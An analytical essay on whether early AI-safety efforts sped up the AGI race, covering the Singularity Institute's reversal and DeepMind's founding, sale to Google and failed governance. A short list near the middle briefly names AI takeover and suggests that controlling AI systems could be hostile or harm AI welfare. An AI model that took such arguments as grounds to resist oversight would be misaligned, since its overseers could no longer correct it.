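# When early action on AI risk backfired, and what that says about studying strategy first

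## The argument from past backfires, and the terms it uses

Since the 2000s a small community of researchers, writers and donors has warned that artificial intelligence could slip out of human control and, at worst, kill everyone. The warnings concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual tasks that people can do. Members of this community, or people they persuaded, helped start, fund or inspire DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which now compete to build AGI. All three are frontier labs, companies that train the most capable AI models of their time.

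Some of those who want to reduce the risk from AI read this history as a lesson about acting too soon. At its strongest, their argument has five steps:

1. The people who acted early on AI risk sped up the race to build AGI, and so raised the risk that they had set out to lower.
2. They did this because their strategy was immature: they acted before they understood where their actions would lead.
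3. More study beforehand would have shown them the danger.
4. Strategy for reducing AI risk is still immature today.
5. So, at the margin, study of strategy now does more good than action.

"At the margin" refers to the next hour or dollar spent, so someone can accept the conclusion and still think that most existing work on AI risk should continue.

### The terms

An action *backfires* when someone takes it to reduce a risk and it leaves the risk higher than it would otherwise have been. For example, a conference on the dangers of AGI backfires if audience members go on to found AGI companies and the danger grows as a result. The danger has to grow for this to count as backfiring, because a person can believe that the conference sped up AI without believing that it raised the risk.

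The *counterfactual* is what would have happened if nobody had taken the action. If DeepMind's founders would have found another investor within a few months, whoever introduced them to their first one changed little. The *sign* of an action is whether its total effect is good or bad, regardless of its size. A method that makes chatbots more obedient may prevent many small harms but also bring in the money to build far more powerful systems. Its sign could then be negative even though every effect anyone noticed in the first year was good.

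*Strategic research* is the study of which goals and actions would reduce AI risk. It includes working out whether a safety team should publish its methods, but not inventing those methods, which is technical work.

A *knowledge failure* is a bad decision that a better understanding of its effects would have prevented, as when a donor funds a careful lab without foreseeing that a less careful one will spring up in response. An *incentive failure* is a bad decision that people make despite available warnings, because money, status, power or rivalry favours it. For example, an executive may expect a product launch to worsen the race but approve it anyway because a competitor will launch next month. Study can prevent the donor's mistake but would do little to stop the executive, who already expects the harm.

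Last, the *value of information* is how much better someone can expect a decision to turn out if they learn something before making it. A study has no such value for a given decision if none of its possible results would change that decision.

### How an action can speed up a race

A race here means competition in which each developer moves faster, or takes less care, because others might get there first. The best-known accusation that safety advocates contributed to such a race came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He was writing about Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has warned for two decades that advanced AI will end in disaster. On 3 February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". In the full post, which Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted*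 (2023) reproduces, Altman credits Yudkowsky with interesting many people in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone respectable would discuss the subject, and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

Altman was needling a critic. The philosopher Émile Torres, who quotes the remark in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024), calls it partly trolling and also correct. A *New York Times* profile of Yudkowsky, syndicated as DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, supports the part about DeepMind. It reports that in 2010 Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to the venture capitalist Peter Thiel, who became their first major investor. Altman was a founder of OpenAI, so he speaks about it from first-hand knowledge. His ranking of Yudkowsky is less well supported, because he did not compare Yudkowsky with others, such as the engineers who made the models work.

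The remark also runs together different routes to a faster race, and they are worth pulling apart, because each has its own counterfactual.

One is persuasion, because a warning that AGI could destroy the world includes the claim that AGI is possible, and some talented listeners act on that part alone. Torres points out that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, contributed to a mailing list that Yudkowsky created in 2001. In 2011, a year after DeepMind began, Legg was calling AGI the top risk of the century. Persuasion is hard to undo. Its effect is also hard to measure, since a person clever enough to build AGI might have come to the idea alone.

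Money works differently, because an introduction to an investor matters a great deal only when nobody else will invest. Thiel invested at such a time, if Altman's description of the climate is right. The Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, another donor who fears AGI, led a $124 million investment round for Anthropic in 2021, when AI companies probably had more sources of funding.

Early action can also backfire by creating a rival. Someone who distrusts the leading company founds a second, which gives both a reason to hurry. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo (2026), a researcher who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, quotes Altman's original pitch to Elon Musk for OpenAI, which argued that humanity would almost certainly build AI anyway, so someone other than Google should do it first. Ngo calls this pattern "jumping down the slippery slope", in which people think an outcome is so inevitable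 that their own contribution hardly matters, and by acting on that belief they do much to bring it about.

Publication is a fourth route, and it does not require anyone to want a race. A technique that makes a model follow instructions makes it both safer to use and easier to sell. Even a plain finding can contribute to a race. In a second post, *Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026), Ngo describes how OpenAI's paper on "scaling laws", the regular way models improve as they grow, did much to convince academic researchers that AGI was plausible.

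Finally, an action can draw in governments or investors on a larger scale than any founder could through introductions. Ngo counts the launch of ChatGPT among the events that most accelerated AI, because many billions of dollars followed it. Governments could also accelerate AI if officials hear that AGI will decide the balance of power between nations and conclude that their own nation needs it first.

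The table lists the cases usually cited and two older ones from outside AI that test the same reasoning. The dates are rough because several of the actions were spread over years. The dates for OpenAI's founding and Open Philanthropy's turn to AI safety come from *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology.

| Years | Case | Suspected route to a faster race |
|---|---|---|
| 1939–1961 | The atomic bomb and the missile gap | Fear of rivals who were further behind than people believed |
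| From 2000 | The Singularity Institute, later MIRI | Persuasion |
| 2010–2014 | DeepMind, from its founding to its sale to Google | Persuasion and money |
| 2015 | OpenAI | Creation of a rival |
| From 2016 | Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety, and its grant to OpenAI | Money and endorsement |
| 2017–2022 | Learning from human feedback | Publication of a useful technique |
| 2021 | Anthropic | Creation of a rival, and investors |
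| From 2023 | The pause letter and campaigns for regulation | Governments, and the industry's response |

### Who makes the argument, and how strongly

Torres makes the harshest version of the historical claim, that nobody has done more to accelerate the AGI race than the people warning against it. Torres also finds it plausible that there would be no race today without them. The resulting recommendation is that politicians stop listening to these people, not that the same people study the problem further.

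Ngo writes as an insider, and is more careful about whether the overall effect was good or bad. *Pragmatism and Pessimization* does not confidently claim that faster progress has been bad for the world, and Ngo admits to being unable to reason reliably about consequences on that scale. Ngo's complaint is that a community that set out to advance safety ahead of capabilities (what AI systems can do) mostly did the reverse, and that people who tend to produce the opposite of their stated goals should not be trusted with great power. Of the critics here, Ngo comes nearest to the fifth step, because Ngo wants the field to stop, admit that it does not yet know how to do this, and rethink. But that rethinking includes calling out powerful people who reason in bad faith, which is not really research.

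Other critics focus on the labs as they are now. Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the AI Safety Camp research programme, argues in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* that a safety researcher who joins DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic does harm in expectation. Ellen says that methods for inspecting and aligning models help the company turn them into products, and that colleagues who hear about a dangerous capability may be inspired to build it. The post also cites Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the forum LessWrong. Habryka worried that Anthropic's plan amounted to "we are the good guys", with the company doing a lot of capabilities research to earn a seat at the table and then behaving better than the others. This was among the reasons Habryka gave for closing a shared office for people working on AI safety.

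Altman has voiced a milder version of the worry. *AI #16*, an issue of a newsletter on AI, quotes him saying he loses sleep over the hypothetical idea that OpenAI had already "done something really bad by launching ChatGPT". The newsletter's view was that founding OpenAI was more likely to have been the mistake.

The widest survey of possible harm comes from someone who thinks the record is probably good. Schmied (2026), in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, has eight entries, and acceleration is only one of them, though the founding of the three labs appears there as the most infamous example. The others are:

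- Work on AI policy can go wrong in many directions. Bad regulation, conflict between great powers and political polarisation are all possible, and so is too much concentration of power, or too little.
- Activists can turn people against the cause.
- Preventing an AI takeover may make a takeover by a few humans more likely, and that might be worse.
- Attempts to control AI systems could set up a hostile relationship with them.
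- Future AI systems may have welfare that counts morally, in which case controlling them could itself do great harm.
- Weak or misleading safety work can give false comfort.
- As the field grows and becomes more professional, its honesty and clarity of thought may decline.

After writing the list, Schmied still puts the chance that AI safety work has been net positive so far at "maybe 60%", and adds that this number would change easily. An estimate that easy to change seems worth researching. But Schmied opens the list with a remark by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, that suggests research may not settle the question. Karnofsky thinks the odds that one's work does good are worse than 51 to 49, and that they move closer to even as one learns of more considerations. If study usually has this effect, it makes people humbler without helping them decide what to do.

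### What would break each step

The claim that early actors made things worse would fail if the same labs, or similar ones, would have appeared at about the same time anyway. Evidence for this would be other investors ready to fund them, or researchers at Google already pursuing the same methods. The claim would also fail if the acceleration came with a larger benefit. One commenter on Ngo's first post argues that Anthropic has done more good safety work than the company that would otherwise be in its place, and that it may well support a pause. Anyone who counts the labs as a harm caused by the safety movement also has to count benefits of this kind.

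If records showed that the founders had encountered the main objections and gone ahead anyway, the case would be an incentive failure rather than a knowledge failure. There is some reason to expect such records. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the early field deliberately kept quiet for fear of setting off a race, so people were thinking about the general danger well before OpenAI existed. But they may not have known which particular actions would set off a race.

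The third step, that more study would have revealed the danger, seems the weakest. Some facts could have emerged only through events. Some people may also be unable to use what study offers. Wei Dai, a long-standing participant in these debates, replied to Ngo that humans, including those at MIRI, are very bad at strategy. Another commenter suggests that capabilities were much easier to advance than safety, so no available plan would have produced a much better ratio of safety to capabilities. In that case, it is not clear that anyone made a mistake. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* (2026), a longer reply, tries to construct better strategies that the field could have followed, but repeatedly finds the same obstacle, that too few people inside the labs shared the field's values.

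There is decent evidence that strategy is still unsettled. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 specialists, describes a field more divided on important questions than an outsider might infer. That is a small sample, and experts in mature fields disagree too. Stronger evidence is that two people who know the history well disagree about how to apply it. Ngo lists four mistakes that he thinks the field is still making: pressing the US government to take AGI more seriously, doing safety research that closely resembles capabilities research, trusting Anthropic too much, and giving up clear thinking about politics for the sake of conformity. His respondent sympathises with the second and fourth, thinks the first is probably not a mistake, and can find no alternative to the third. This step of the argument would fail if the field's strategic judgments had begun to converge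 and hold up over time, but some have swung instead. *Have we already lost?* (2026) recounts that plans that depended on Anthropic having some of the best models looked suspect until the company caught up with OpenAI, and now look much more plausible. The swing does suggest that the field is immature, but people changed their minds because of how the competition went, and it isn't clear that more study would have changed them sooner.

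Even if all of that holds, the conclusion could still be wrong. The famous cases might not be representative of early action, or the delay might do more harm than the study prevents. Study is also not always separate from action. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) was about as careful as any strategic research the field had produced. It became a bestseller and, according to Transformer, was part of the motivation for founding OpenAI.

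## The Singularity Institute: a project to build superintelligence that reversed itself

On 27 July 2000, Brian and Sabine Atkins and the 20-year-old Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became MIRI. The Atkinses funded it. The "singularity" is a predicted moment when minds smarter than human ones begin to determine the future. According to *The Optimist*, Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of Sam Altman, the institute originally aimed to bring that moment closer. Hagey writes that within about eight months Yudkowsky had concluded that a superintelligence (an AI far more intelligent than any person) would not be good by default, and the institute turned to making AI safe.

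This case supports studying strategy before acting, because thinking changed a strategy before anyone had built anything dangerous. It is also unusually well documented, since in September 2008 Yudkowsky wrote a series of essays about his own mistakes. The essays are recollections, though, and he wrote them partly to persuade other would-be builders of AGI to stop and think. In one of them, *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he admits that he isn't sure what order the events happened in, or in which year. A reader who remembered the period replied that most of the change had happened about a year earlier than he said.

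### Why he expected a superintelligence to be good

*My Childhood Death Spiral* traces the mistake to Yudkowsky's high regard for intelligence as a teenager. He came across the idea of the singularity in 1996 and immediately decided to spend his life creating it. When someone asked how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral, he thought they were refusing to face how much intelligence matters. He had used his intelligence to work out his own ethics, and nobody can explain a puzzle about cooperation to a chimpanzee, so it seemed to him that a much more intelligent being would be much more moral.

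By 1997 he had turned this into something like a proof, which he reconstructs in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. Let *p* be the probability that life has a meaning, in the sense that some outcomes really are better than others. If life has no meaning, every outcome is worth zero. The expected value of any action is then

*p* × (its value if life has meaning) + (1 − *p*) × 0.

The second term is the same for every action, so it can't affect which action is best, and one may as well assume that life has meaning. Humans have argued for millennia about what that meaning is without settling it, so by this argument they should build a machine clever enough to find out. Anyone who objected that the machine might wipe out humanity had to be claiming either that wiping out humanity was right or that nothing was, and if nothing was right, there was no reason not to build it.

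The arithmetic is correct, but Yudkowsky assumed that any mind that worked out what was "right" would be compelled to do it, and so a superintelligence would too. He neither stated nor defended this assumption. The argument also omits a possibility that most people would think of first, that humans might prefer to stay alive whether or not there is an objective reason why they should.

He also had an argument for hurrying. He feared that people would develop weapons based on nanotechnology (machinery built at the scale of molecules) before they had a superintelligence, and that humanity might not survive the interval. So he thought he had to go ahead with the best concepts he had at the time. He had thought about strategy for years and concluded that he should go faster.

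### How he found the mistake

Yudkowsky's reversal began with a sense of obligation to a donor. According to *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he noticed in 2000 that some people might want an AI not to kill them even if life were meaningless. Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute, was presumably one of them. Yudkowsky felt that someone who helps you out of altruism should not come to regret it, so he set out to make what he thought was a small fix, a fallback morality for the AI in case it found no meaning to act on.

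The patch required him to ask how a programmer would write a morality into a machine. He could not answer this technical question by appealing to a mysterious essence of rightness that the machine would discover for itself. He now thinks that his reasons for taking up the question did not matter, only that he began working on the details and got better at it.

His plans changed much more slowly than his beliefs. In June 2001 he published *Creating Friendly AI*, "friendly" being his word for AI that is safe and benevolent by design. But he regarded friendliness as a sort of insurance, and still meant to start programming as soon as the institute had enough money. He also still thought scientists should share everything they found. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, the institute's stated purpose on its tax forms for 2000 to 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".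 So after the eight months that Hagey describes, the institute still wanted to build a superintelligence, though of a different kind.

The real stop came late in 2002, and it did not result from planned study. Yudkowsky had been writing about how natural selection produced human intelligence, and he thought of the two as opposites. Then he tried to write a science-fiction story about a physical effect that forced certain outcomes without any mind or evolution behind it. Comparing the three, he saw that each was a process that steers the future into a narrow range of possibilities. Such a process can steer towards anything. He concluded that his 1997 design, so far as it was coherent, would have turned everything within reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run, and killed everyone along the way.

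This case is awkward evidence for the value of strategic research. If a donor had paid Yudkowsky in 1999 to study strategy for another year, he would probably have produced a better-defended version of the 1997 argument. Detailed work on a neighbouring technical problem, followed by a lucky comparison, helped him see the mistake. By his count this took six years, though the right objection had been available near the start. It seems fair to call this a knowledge failure, since he did not expect the harm and changed course once he understood it. But he already had the relevant warning, and lacked a way of thinking about minds that would have made him take it seriously.

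### What it cost to stop

By 2002 the institute had no working AI, no product and no investors expecting a return, so it had very little to give up. Hagey reports that the Atkinses were understanding about the change, and that the institute could not have afforded to hire a team of AI researchers anyway. Even Yudkowsky's sense of duty to his funder led him to look for the flaw, where a duty to shareholders would more likely have made him release something.

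Yudkowsky still risked losing status if he stopped. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) writes that audiences and fellow researchers gave credit to people who had code, or who at least said they were ready to write some. If you admit you aren't ready, "your status drops like a depleted uranium balloon". He thinks this was a large part of why he kept going through 2001, though he adds that he had absorbed the attitude himself and didn't only fear what others would think. So this incentive delayed the correction even at a tiny charity. At a company with a payroll and a promised launch date, it would be far stronger, and there would be a financial incentive too.

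The case therefore supports only the claim that study can redirect a project while that is still easy. It is little evidence of whether study would have redirected a lab with hundreds of employees. It is also hard to know how much harm the reversal prevented. Yudkowsky himself refuses to say that he almost destroyed the world, because he thinks the claim would flatter him. A handful of people with little money and a confused design were unlikely to build a superintelligence in the early 2000s. Most of the good or harm the institute did came afterwards, through the people it influenced.

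### The lesson did not transfer

One of those people, Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, commented on the same essay. He summarised Yudkowsky's plan as first finding an extremely robust solution to the problem of friendliness, and only then building a powerful AGI. Legg thought this was risky because someone working on friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He also thought that solving friendliness would take longer than building an AGI without it, so a group that started with friendliness was unlikely to build the first AGI. In a later comment he added that Yudkowsky was attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods, and so was unlikely to affect the future of humanity.

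Yudkowsky replied that friendliness is not a module that researchers can add to a finished AI, and that they would not see what the problem demands until they stopped thinking about rivals and time pressure. Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, wrote that there is no point in finishing sooner unless you know that your plan leads to a good outcome. Carl Shulman, who also studied these questions, accepted that it can make sense to cut back on precautions when a more reckless competitor might otherwise win, but he wrote that people apply this argument in a biased way.

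Legg and Yudkowsky both had a point. If Legg was right about the timing, a careful group that finishes second protects nobody unless the winner adopts its work. But finishing first achieves nothing good if the problem is as hard as Yudkowsky thought. More study of the danger would not have settled which consideration mattered more, because Legg already knew the argument about the danger and disagreed about what to do. This counts somewhat against the view that the founders of the labs simply hadn't thought enough.

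Other builders rejected the premise. Ben Goertzel, who was also working on AGI, accepted that it could threaten human existence. But in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* he rejected the stronger claim that an advanced AGI without a provably friendly design would probably end in disaster. He said he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear logical argument for this claim, so he had to construct one himself. Yudkowsky had become convinced after six years of thinking, but he had not yet set out his argument in a form that a sceptical expert could check step by step. Strategic research has limited influence on what other people do if it stays in one person's head or is spread over hundreds of blog posts.

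### The summits

Meanwhile, the institute was building an audience through the Singularity Summits, conferences on advanced AI and the future that began at Stanford University in 2006. Its speakers could now warn about the dangers. But the people most likely to attend were those excited about the singularity, and some of them had the skill or money to help bring it about.

The reversal of 2000–2002 gave the institute no particular reason to avoid this. Yudkowsky had learned that a superintelligence could be dangerous, but not that talking about one could be. In 2006 the institute still officially intended to build a friendly superintelligence, and it needed recruits and donors to do so. The summits are also hard to reconcile with Transformer's account of an early field that deliberately kept quiet. Some people may have done so, but the field's best-known organisation was running a public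 conference.

How much the summits added is uncertain. The computer scientist Hans Moravec had predicted machines with human-level intelligence in a 1988 book, and Ray Kurzweil had published two popular and very optimistic books on the subject by 2005. Talented people could easily have got the idea of building AGI from these books. However, the 2010 summit led to DeepMind's founders being introduced to the investor Peter Thiel, which reading a book would not have done. This is the clearest known consequence of the summits.

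Thiel also shows how a supporter can keep the enthusiasm and drop the warning. *Timeline of AI safety* lists him among the key funders of the field before 2013, and gives 2015 as apparently the last year he donated to it. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer* reports on recordings of a lecture he gave in September 2025. He described the Antichrist of this century as a Luddite who wants to stop all science, and named Yudkowsky as an example of the type.

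### From private research to public warning

In 2013 the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and sold the "Singularity" brand to Singularity University, a separate organisation. The new name fitted a narrower plan. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky told Holden Karnofsky that civilisation did not seem to be handling the friendliness of AI on its own and that he didn't expect this to change, so the mission was "just go do it". MIRI would find people who could map the theoretical problems, and would raise enough money to pay them. It would leave community-building, as far as possible, to a sister organisation that taught reasoning skills.

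This plan applied the lesson of 2002 by requiring the theory to be ready before anyone started programming an AGI. It did not address Legg's objection that the theory would take too long.

In late 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep its research private by default and publish only what it chose to release. One of its reasons was that results about how to build AI safely might also help others build it sooner. In 2001 Yudkowsky had held the opposite view, associating openness with the good side and secrecy with the bad. He later admitted that he had not yet read about the Manhattan Project, where the physicists Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi had argued over the same question. The institute took 17 years to change its policy, and a little ordinary study probably would have helped, because the history was in print and he could have read it in a few days.

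Outsiders cannot tell whether the secrecy policy did any good, because they have not seen the work. If MIRI had nothing that would have sped up AI, the policy prevented no harm. It also made it harder for donors to judge whether to keep funding MIRI, which had been a tiny charity in 2002 but received $3.75 million from Open Philanthropy in 2017. In December 2020 MIRI announced that the main line of research behind the policy had largely failed.

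After that it turned to the public. In 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for governments to shut down the development of advanced AI, and in January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and communication ahead of technical research. Its announcement linked back to *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. The link fits, because MIRI was now asking the whole industry to admit that it was not ready, as Yudkowsky had admitted to himself in 2002. But MIRI changed course less because of study than because its own research had stalled while AI systems improved quickly, and Legg's forecast that safety would take longer than capabilities had begun to look right.

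A public warning also depends on trust in the person who gives it, and Yudkowsky's early history can count for or against him. He was badly wrong for six years, then said so in detail. In 2008 a commenter asked how much those failures had lowered his confidence in his current thinking. In 2022, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* addressed the wider question of how much weight his estimates deserve, though its author later wrote that a second version should either drop its overall claim about deference or defend it more explicitly.

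In 2023 Yudkowsky said that a pause of a few years would not be long enough to solve AI alignment, and that he hoped to use the time to make people more intelligent by biological means. He had considered this part of the current strategy before he specialised in AI. In December 2002 he wrote that he would like research organisations to pursue it, but that it would need at least $100 million a year to get started and that humanity was not paying enough attention to support it.

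## DeepMind: from a warning about superintelligence to a lab inside Google

DeepMind is the oldest of the three labs. Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former video-game designer, founded it in London in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. People who worried about superintelligence influenced at least one of the founders, introduced the company to its first major investor and supplied some of its early money. Google bought it in January 2014. Whether the involvement of people worried about superintelligence backfired depends largely on how many of these steps would have happened without them.

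### The founders

Legg began to take superintelligence seriously after hearing Yudkowsky give a talk in 2000. Yudkowsky was still trying to hasten superintelligence for most of that year, so the talk may well have been closer to a recruitment speech than a warning.

By 2009 Legg was giving the warning himself. Sebastian Mallaby, Hassabis's biographer, says a lecture Legg gave that year led to the founding of DeepMind. He described a recording of it to the podcaster Ferriss in *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*. In the recording, Legg predicts that superintelligence will arrive in about 2030 and says that people may not be able to control it. When someone in the audience objects that he hasn't offered a remedy, Legg, close to giggling, repeats the question of how to stop it. Mallaby thinks he laughed because annihilation is too absurd to contemplate. Legg knew about the general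 danger before DeepMind existed, and he had no answer to it.

Hassabis and Legg had met at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit at University College London, and in 2009 they bonded over this danger. Hassabis would probably have tried to build AGI in any case. Mallaby (2026), in *The Infinity Machine*, writes that he was never part of the singularity crowd. In his late teens Hassabis read Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, which persuaded him that computers could eventually do whatever brains do. Mallaby dates his determination to build superintelligence to the age of about 17, years before the Singularity Institute existed. When Ferriss asked whether Hassabis would have built DeepMind without reading the novel *Ender's Game*, Mallaby cited this early determination and said he "would've done AI anyway". The same reasoning applies to Yudkowsky's influence.

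It is less clear what Legg would have done if he had never heard the talk. He might have stayed in academic research, and Hassabis would then have needed another partner who believed in AGI when few serious researchers did. Hassabis might have found one, but it could have taken a while.

### The first investors

Hassabis struggled to raise money for DeepMind. In 2010 AI could not reliably recognise a cat in a photograph, and most investors thought a company that planned to build AGI was absurd. The closest he had come to a real backer was David Gammon, an eccentric financier who saw something religious in the project. Yudkowsky then introduced Hassabis to Peter Thiel.

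*Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that Hassabis had spent a year preparing for the meeting. He planned to talk about chess, which he had played at a very high level as a boy, because he knew Thiel loved it. Thiel and his venture capital firm, Founders Fund, invested £1.4 million (roughly $2.25 million). Mallaby says this bought half the company.

Hassabis had spent a year preparing to meet Thiel, so he would probably have looked for another way to reach him. The introduction also wasn't enough to secure the investment. Mallaby gives much of the credit to Luke Nosek, a partner at Founders Fund who was looking for the next Elon Musk. Hassabis's refusal to leave London put off Thiel and the other partners, but Nosek won them over by offering to fly there for board meetings. However, Thiel also funded the Singularity Institute, so it is unclear whether he would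 have been interested in AGI without the AI-risk community. Perhaps he would, since he liked bets that other investors thought foolish.

An auction two years later puts a rough limit on how much the introduction can have mattered. In autumn 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, and two of his students published a paper showing that a neural network could recognise common objects with surprising accuracy. The three then auctioned themselves. DeepMind soon dropped out, Microsoft and the Chinese company Baidu bid much higher, and Google won with a bid of $44 million. From then on, a team with good researchers in this field could expect large companies to pay for them.

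If Hassabis had found no backers in 2010, he would most likely have started DeepMind in 2012 or 2013, or taken a job running research at Google or Facebook. AI as a whole would probably have been delayed less than DeepMind, since Hinton's work did not depend on DeepMind. Even a year's delay would matter to people who think safety research mainly lacks time, but it is much less than preventing the race altogether.

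Jaan Tallinn also invested. His investment is the clearest case of money from the AI-risk community, because he might not have backed an AI company at all if he had not been thinking about the danger.

Musk invested in DeepMind after Hassabis, who was building AI himself, warned him about its dangers. They met in 2012 at a conference organised by Thiel's fund, and Hassabis later visited Musk at his rocket company, SpaceX. According to Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, Musk told him that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness if civilisation collapsed on Earth. Hassabis suggested adding AI to his list of threats. Musk said nothing for almost a minute, decided that Hassabis might be right, and invested $5 million as a way to monitor what DeepMind was doing.

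That money was more than double Thiel's first investment, and Founders Fund's enthusiasm was fading. As the rounds grew larger, its partners asked what the product would be. Hassabis thought the question showed they hadn't understood what AGI meant. The firm pulled out at the last minute from leading the third round, though it still invested. According to *Book review*, a discussion of Mallaby's book on the forum LessWrong, Thiel had decided by late 2012 that DeepMind was too expensive and too mainstream.

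Musk's investment worked badly as a way of controlling the technology. Within weeks of the lunch, he described DeepMind to his friend Larry Page, then Google's chief executive. According to the LessWrong reviewer's summary of Mallaby's account, Musk's bragging may have prompted Google to buy the company. Page also saw a demonstration of DeepMind's system learning to play Atari games, so he might have become interested without Musk. But Musk had invested out of fear, and he may have led Page to DeepMind even though Page thought that machines surpassing humans would simply be the next stage of evolution.

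### The sale to Google

Hassabis had always told his employees that DeepMind would stay independent, which he believed was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. Hinton's auction changed his mind by showing how much large companies would pay for researchers. He also disliked fundraising, and he wanted more computing power than his investors could easily buy.

By the end of 2012 both Google and Facebook wanted to buy DeepMind. The founders' conditions were that nobody use its technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee its AGI. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook offered the founders more money but refused the conditions. Hassabis also came away thinking that Zuckerberg couldn't see why AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Google offered $650 million and accepted both conditions.

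Musk heard about the plan at the end of 2013 and tried, with Nosek, to raise the money to stop it. Isaacson writes that during a party in Los Angeles, the two went into an upstairs closet and spent an hour on Skype trying to change Hassabis's mind. Musk argued that Page should not control the future of AI, but the sale went ahead.

The founders' fear of AGI probably affected the terms of the sale more than whether it happened. DeepMind's research was expensive, its main investor was hesitant, and Google and Facebook were both bidding, so it was likely to end up inside one of them. Founders who weren't worried about AGI might have taken Facebook's larger offer. The LessWrong reviewer thinks staying independent was possible but hard, and points to OpenAI and Anthropic as examples. But those two raised their billions in 2019 and later, when investors had much better evidence that AI worked.

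Google spent close to $10 billion on DeepMind's research over the next decade, by Mallaby's estimate, which is around 4,000 times Thiel's first cheque. If DeepMind sped up AI, most of the speedup came from this money, and Google did not spend it out of fear of AI. Google could spend it on DeepMind only because the company had survived its first three years. Without DeepMind, though, Google would presumably have given much of the money to Hinton and his students, whom it already employed, and to similar researchers.

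### The board that met once

The oversight board first met on 14 August 2015, in a conference room at SpaceX. Page, Hassabis and Musk attended, along with Google's chairman Eric Schmidt, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and a few others. Musk decided the board was worthless, and it never met again.

Within months Musk helped found a rival lab, OpenAI, and Hoffman later sat on its board. *The Infinity Machine* describes Hassabis's anger. He had invited the two men in good faith, and he believed they had used what they heard about DeepMind's plans to double-cross him.

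The betrayal also damaged Hassabis's safety strategy, which assumed that there would be one leading project. He imagined gathering the best scientists at a secluded research centre, like the Manhattan Project, to take the last steps towards superintelligence with great care. This could work only if the other people able to build AGI agreed to join him. The board had a similar weakness, because it needed members who understood AGI and took it seriously, and in 2015 such people were quite likely to want their own lab.

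### Project Mario

Hassabis and Suleyman next looked for an arrangement with legal force. In *The Infinity Machine*, Mallaby recounts their negotiations with Google, code-named Project Mario. The proposal was for a board with three members from DeepMind, three from Google's parent company Alphabet, and three independents. Neither side would have had a majority, so the independents would have decided any dispute between them. Alphabet could have been outvoted six to three at a company it owned and paid for.

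The founders needed money from elsewhere to make a departure believable. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* reports that they recruited Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards spinning DeepMind out of Google, and that lawyers and bankers worked on the separation for three years. The pledge would have covered only about a year of DeepMind's research at the average rate Google paid. Google also owned the whole company, so the founders could threaten to resign but could not take DeepMind with them unless Google agreed.

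In 2018 the talks produced a term sheet, an outline of a deal for lawyers to turn into binding contracts. The deal collapsed, and DeepMind stayed under Google's control.

Mallaby concludes that the effort failed because of skewed incentives. This is plausible because, as DeepMind's research became more valuable, Google had more to lose by giving up control and very little to gain. The founders had conflicting incentives too, because leaving would have meant losing Google's computers and falling behind the rivals they were worried about.

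Hassabis came to regard the talks as futile. His view deserves some suspicion, since he failed to get independence and then did very well without it. But if he is right, the main lesson is that a company's legal structure can't be counted on to restrain it once the technology is valuable enough.

A little more study might still have helped if it had come earlier. The founders' bargaining power was greatest before the sale, when Google and Facebook both wanted to buy DeepMind. They used it to get a promise of a board, but apparently not one with enough power to survive its first disagreement. A few weeks with a good corporate lawyer in 2013 might have achieved more than the three years of talks that came later. But Google might have walked away from stronger terms, since Zuckerberg had refused even the weaker ones.

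The ban on military use has not held either. In 2018, after its staff protested against a defence contract, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that Google removed the pledge in February 2025. In April 2026 it signed a deal that lets the Pentagon use DeepMind's Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees signed a letter asking Google to reconsider. Alex Turner, who had spent over two years on DeepMind's safety team, resigned in June after months of arguing against the deal internally.

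### Hassabis gives up daily control

DeepMind had no board or separate legal structure, so its independence depended heavily on Hassabis's standing inside Google. On 5 August 2026 he gave up running the lab. Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and would keep leading Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over the lab as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai.

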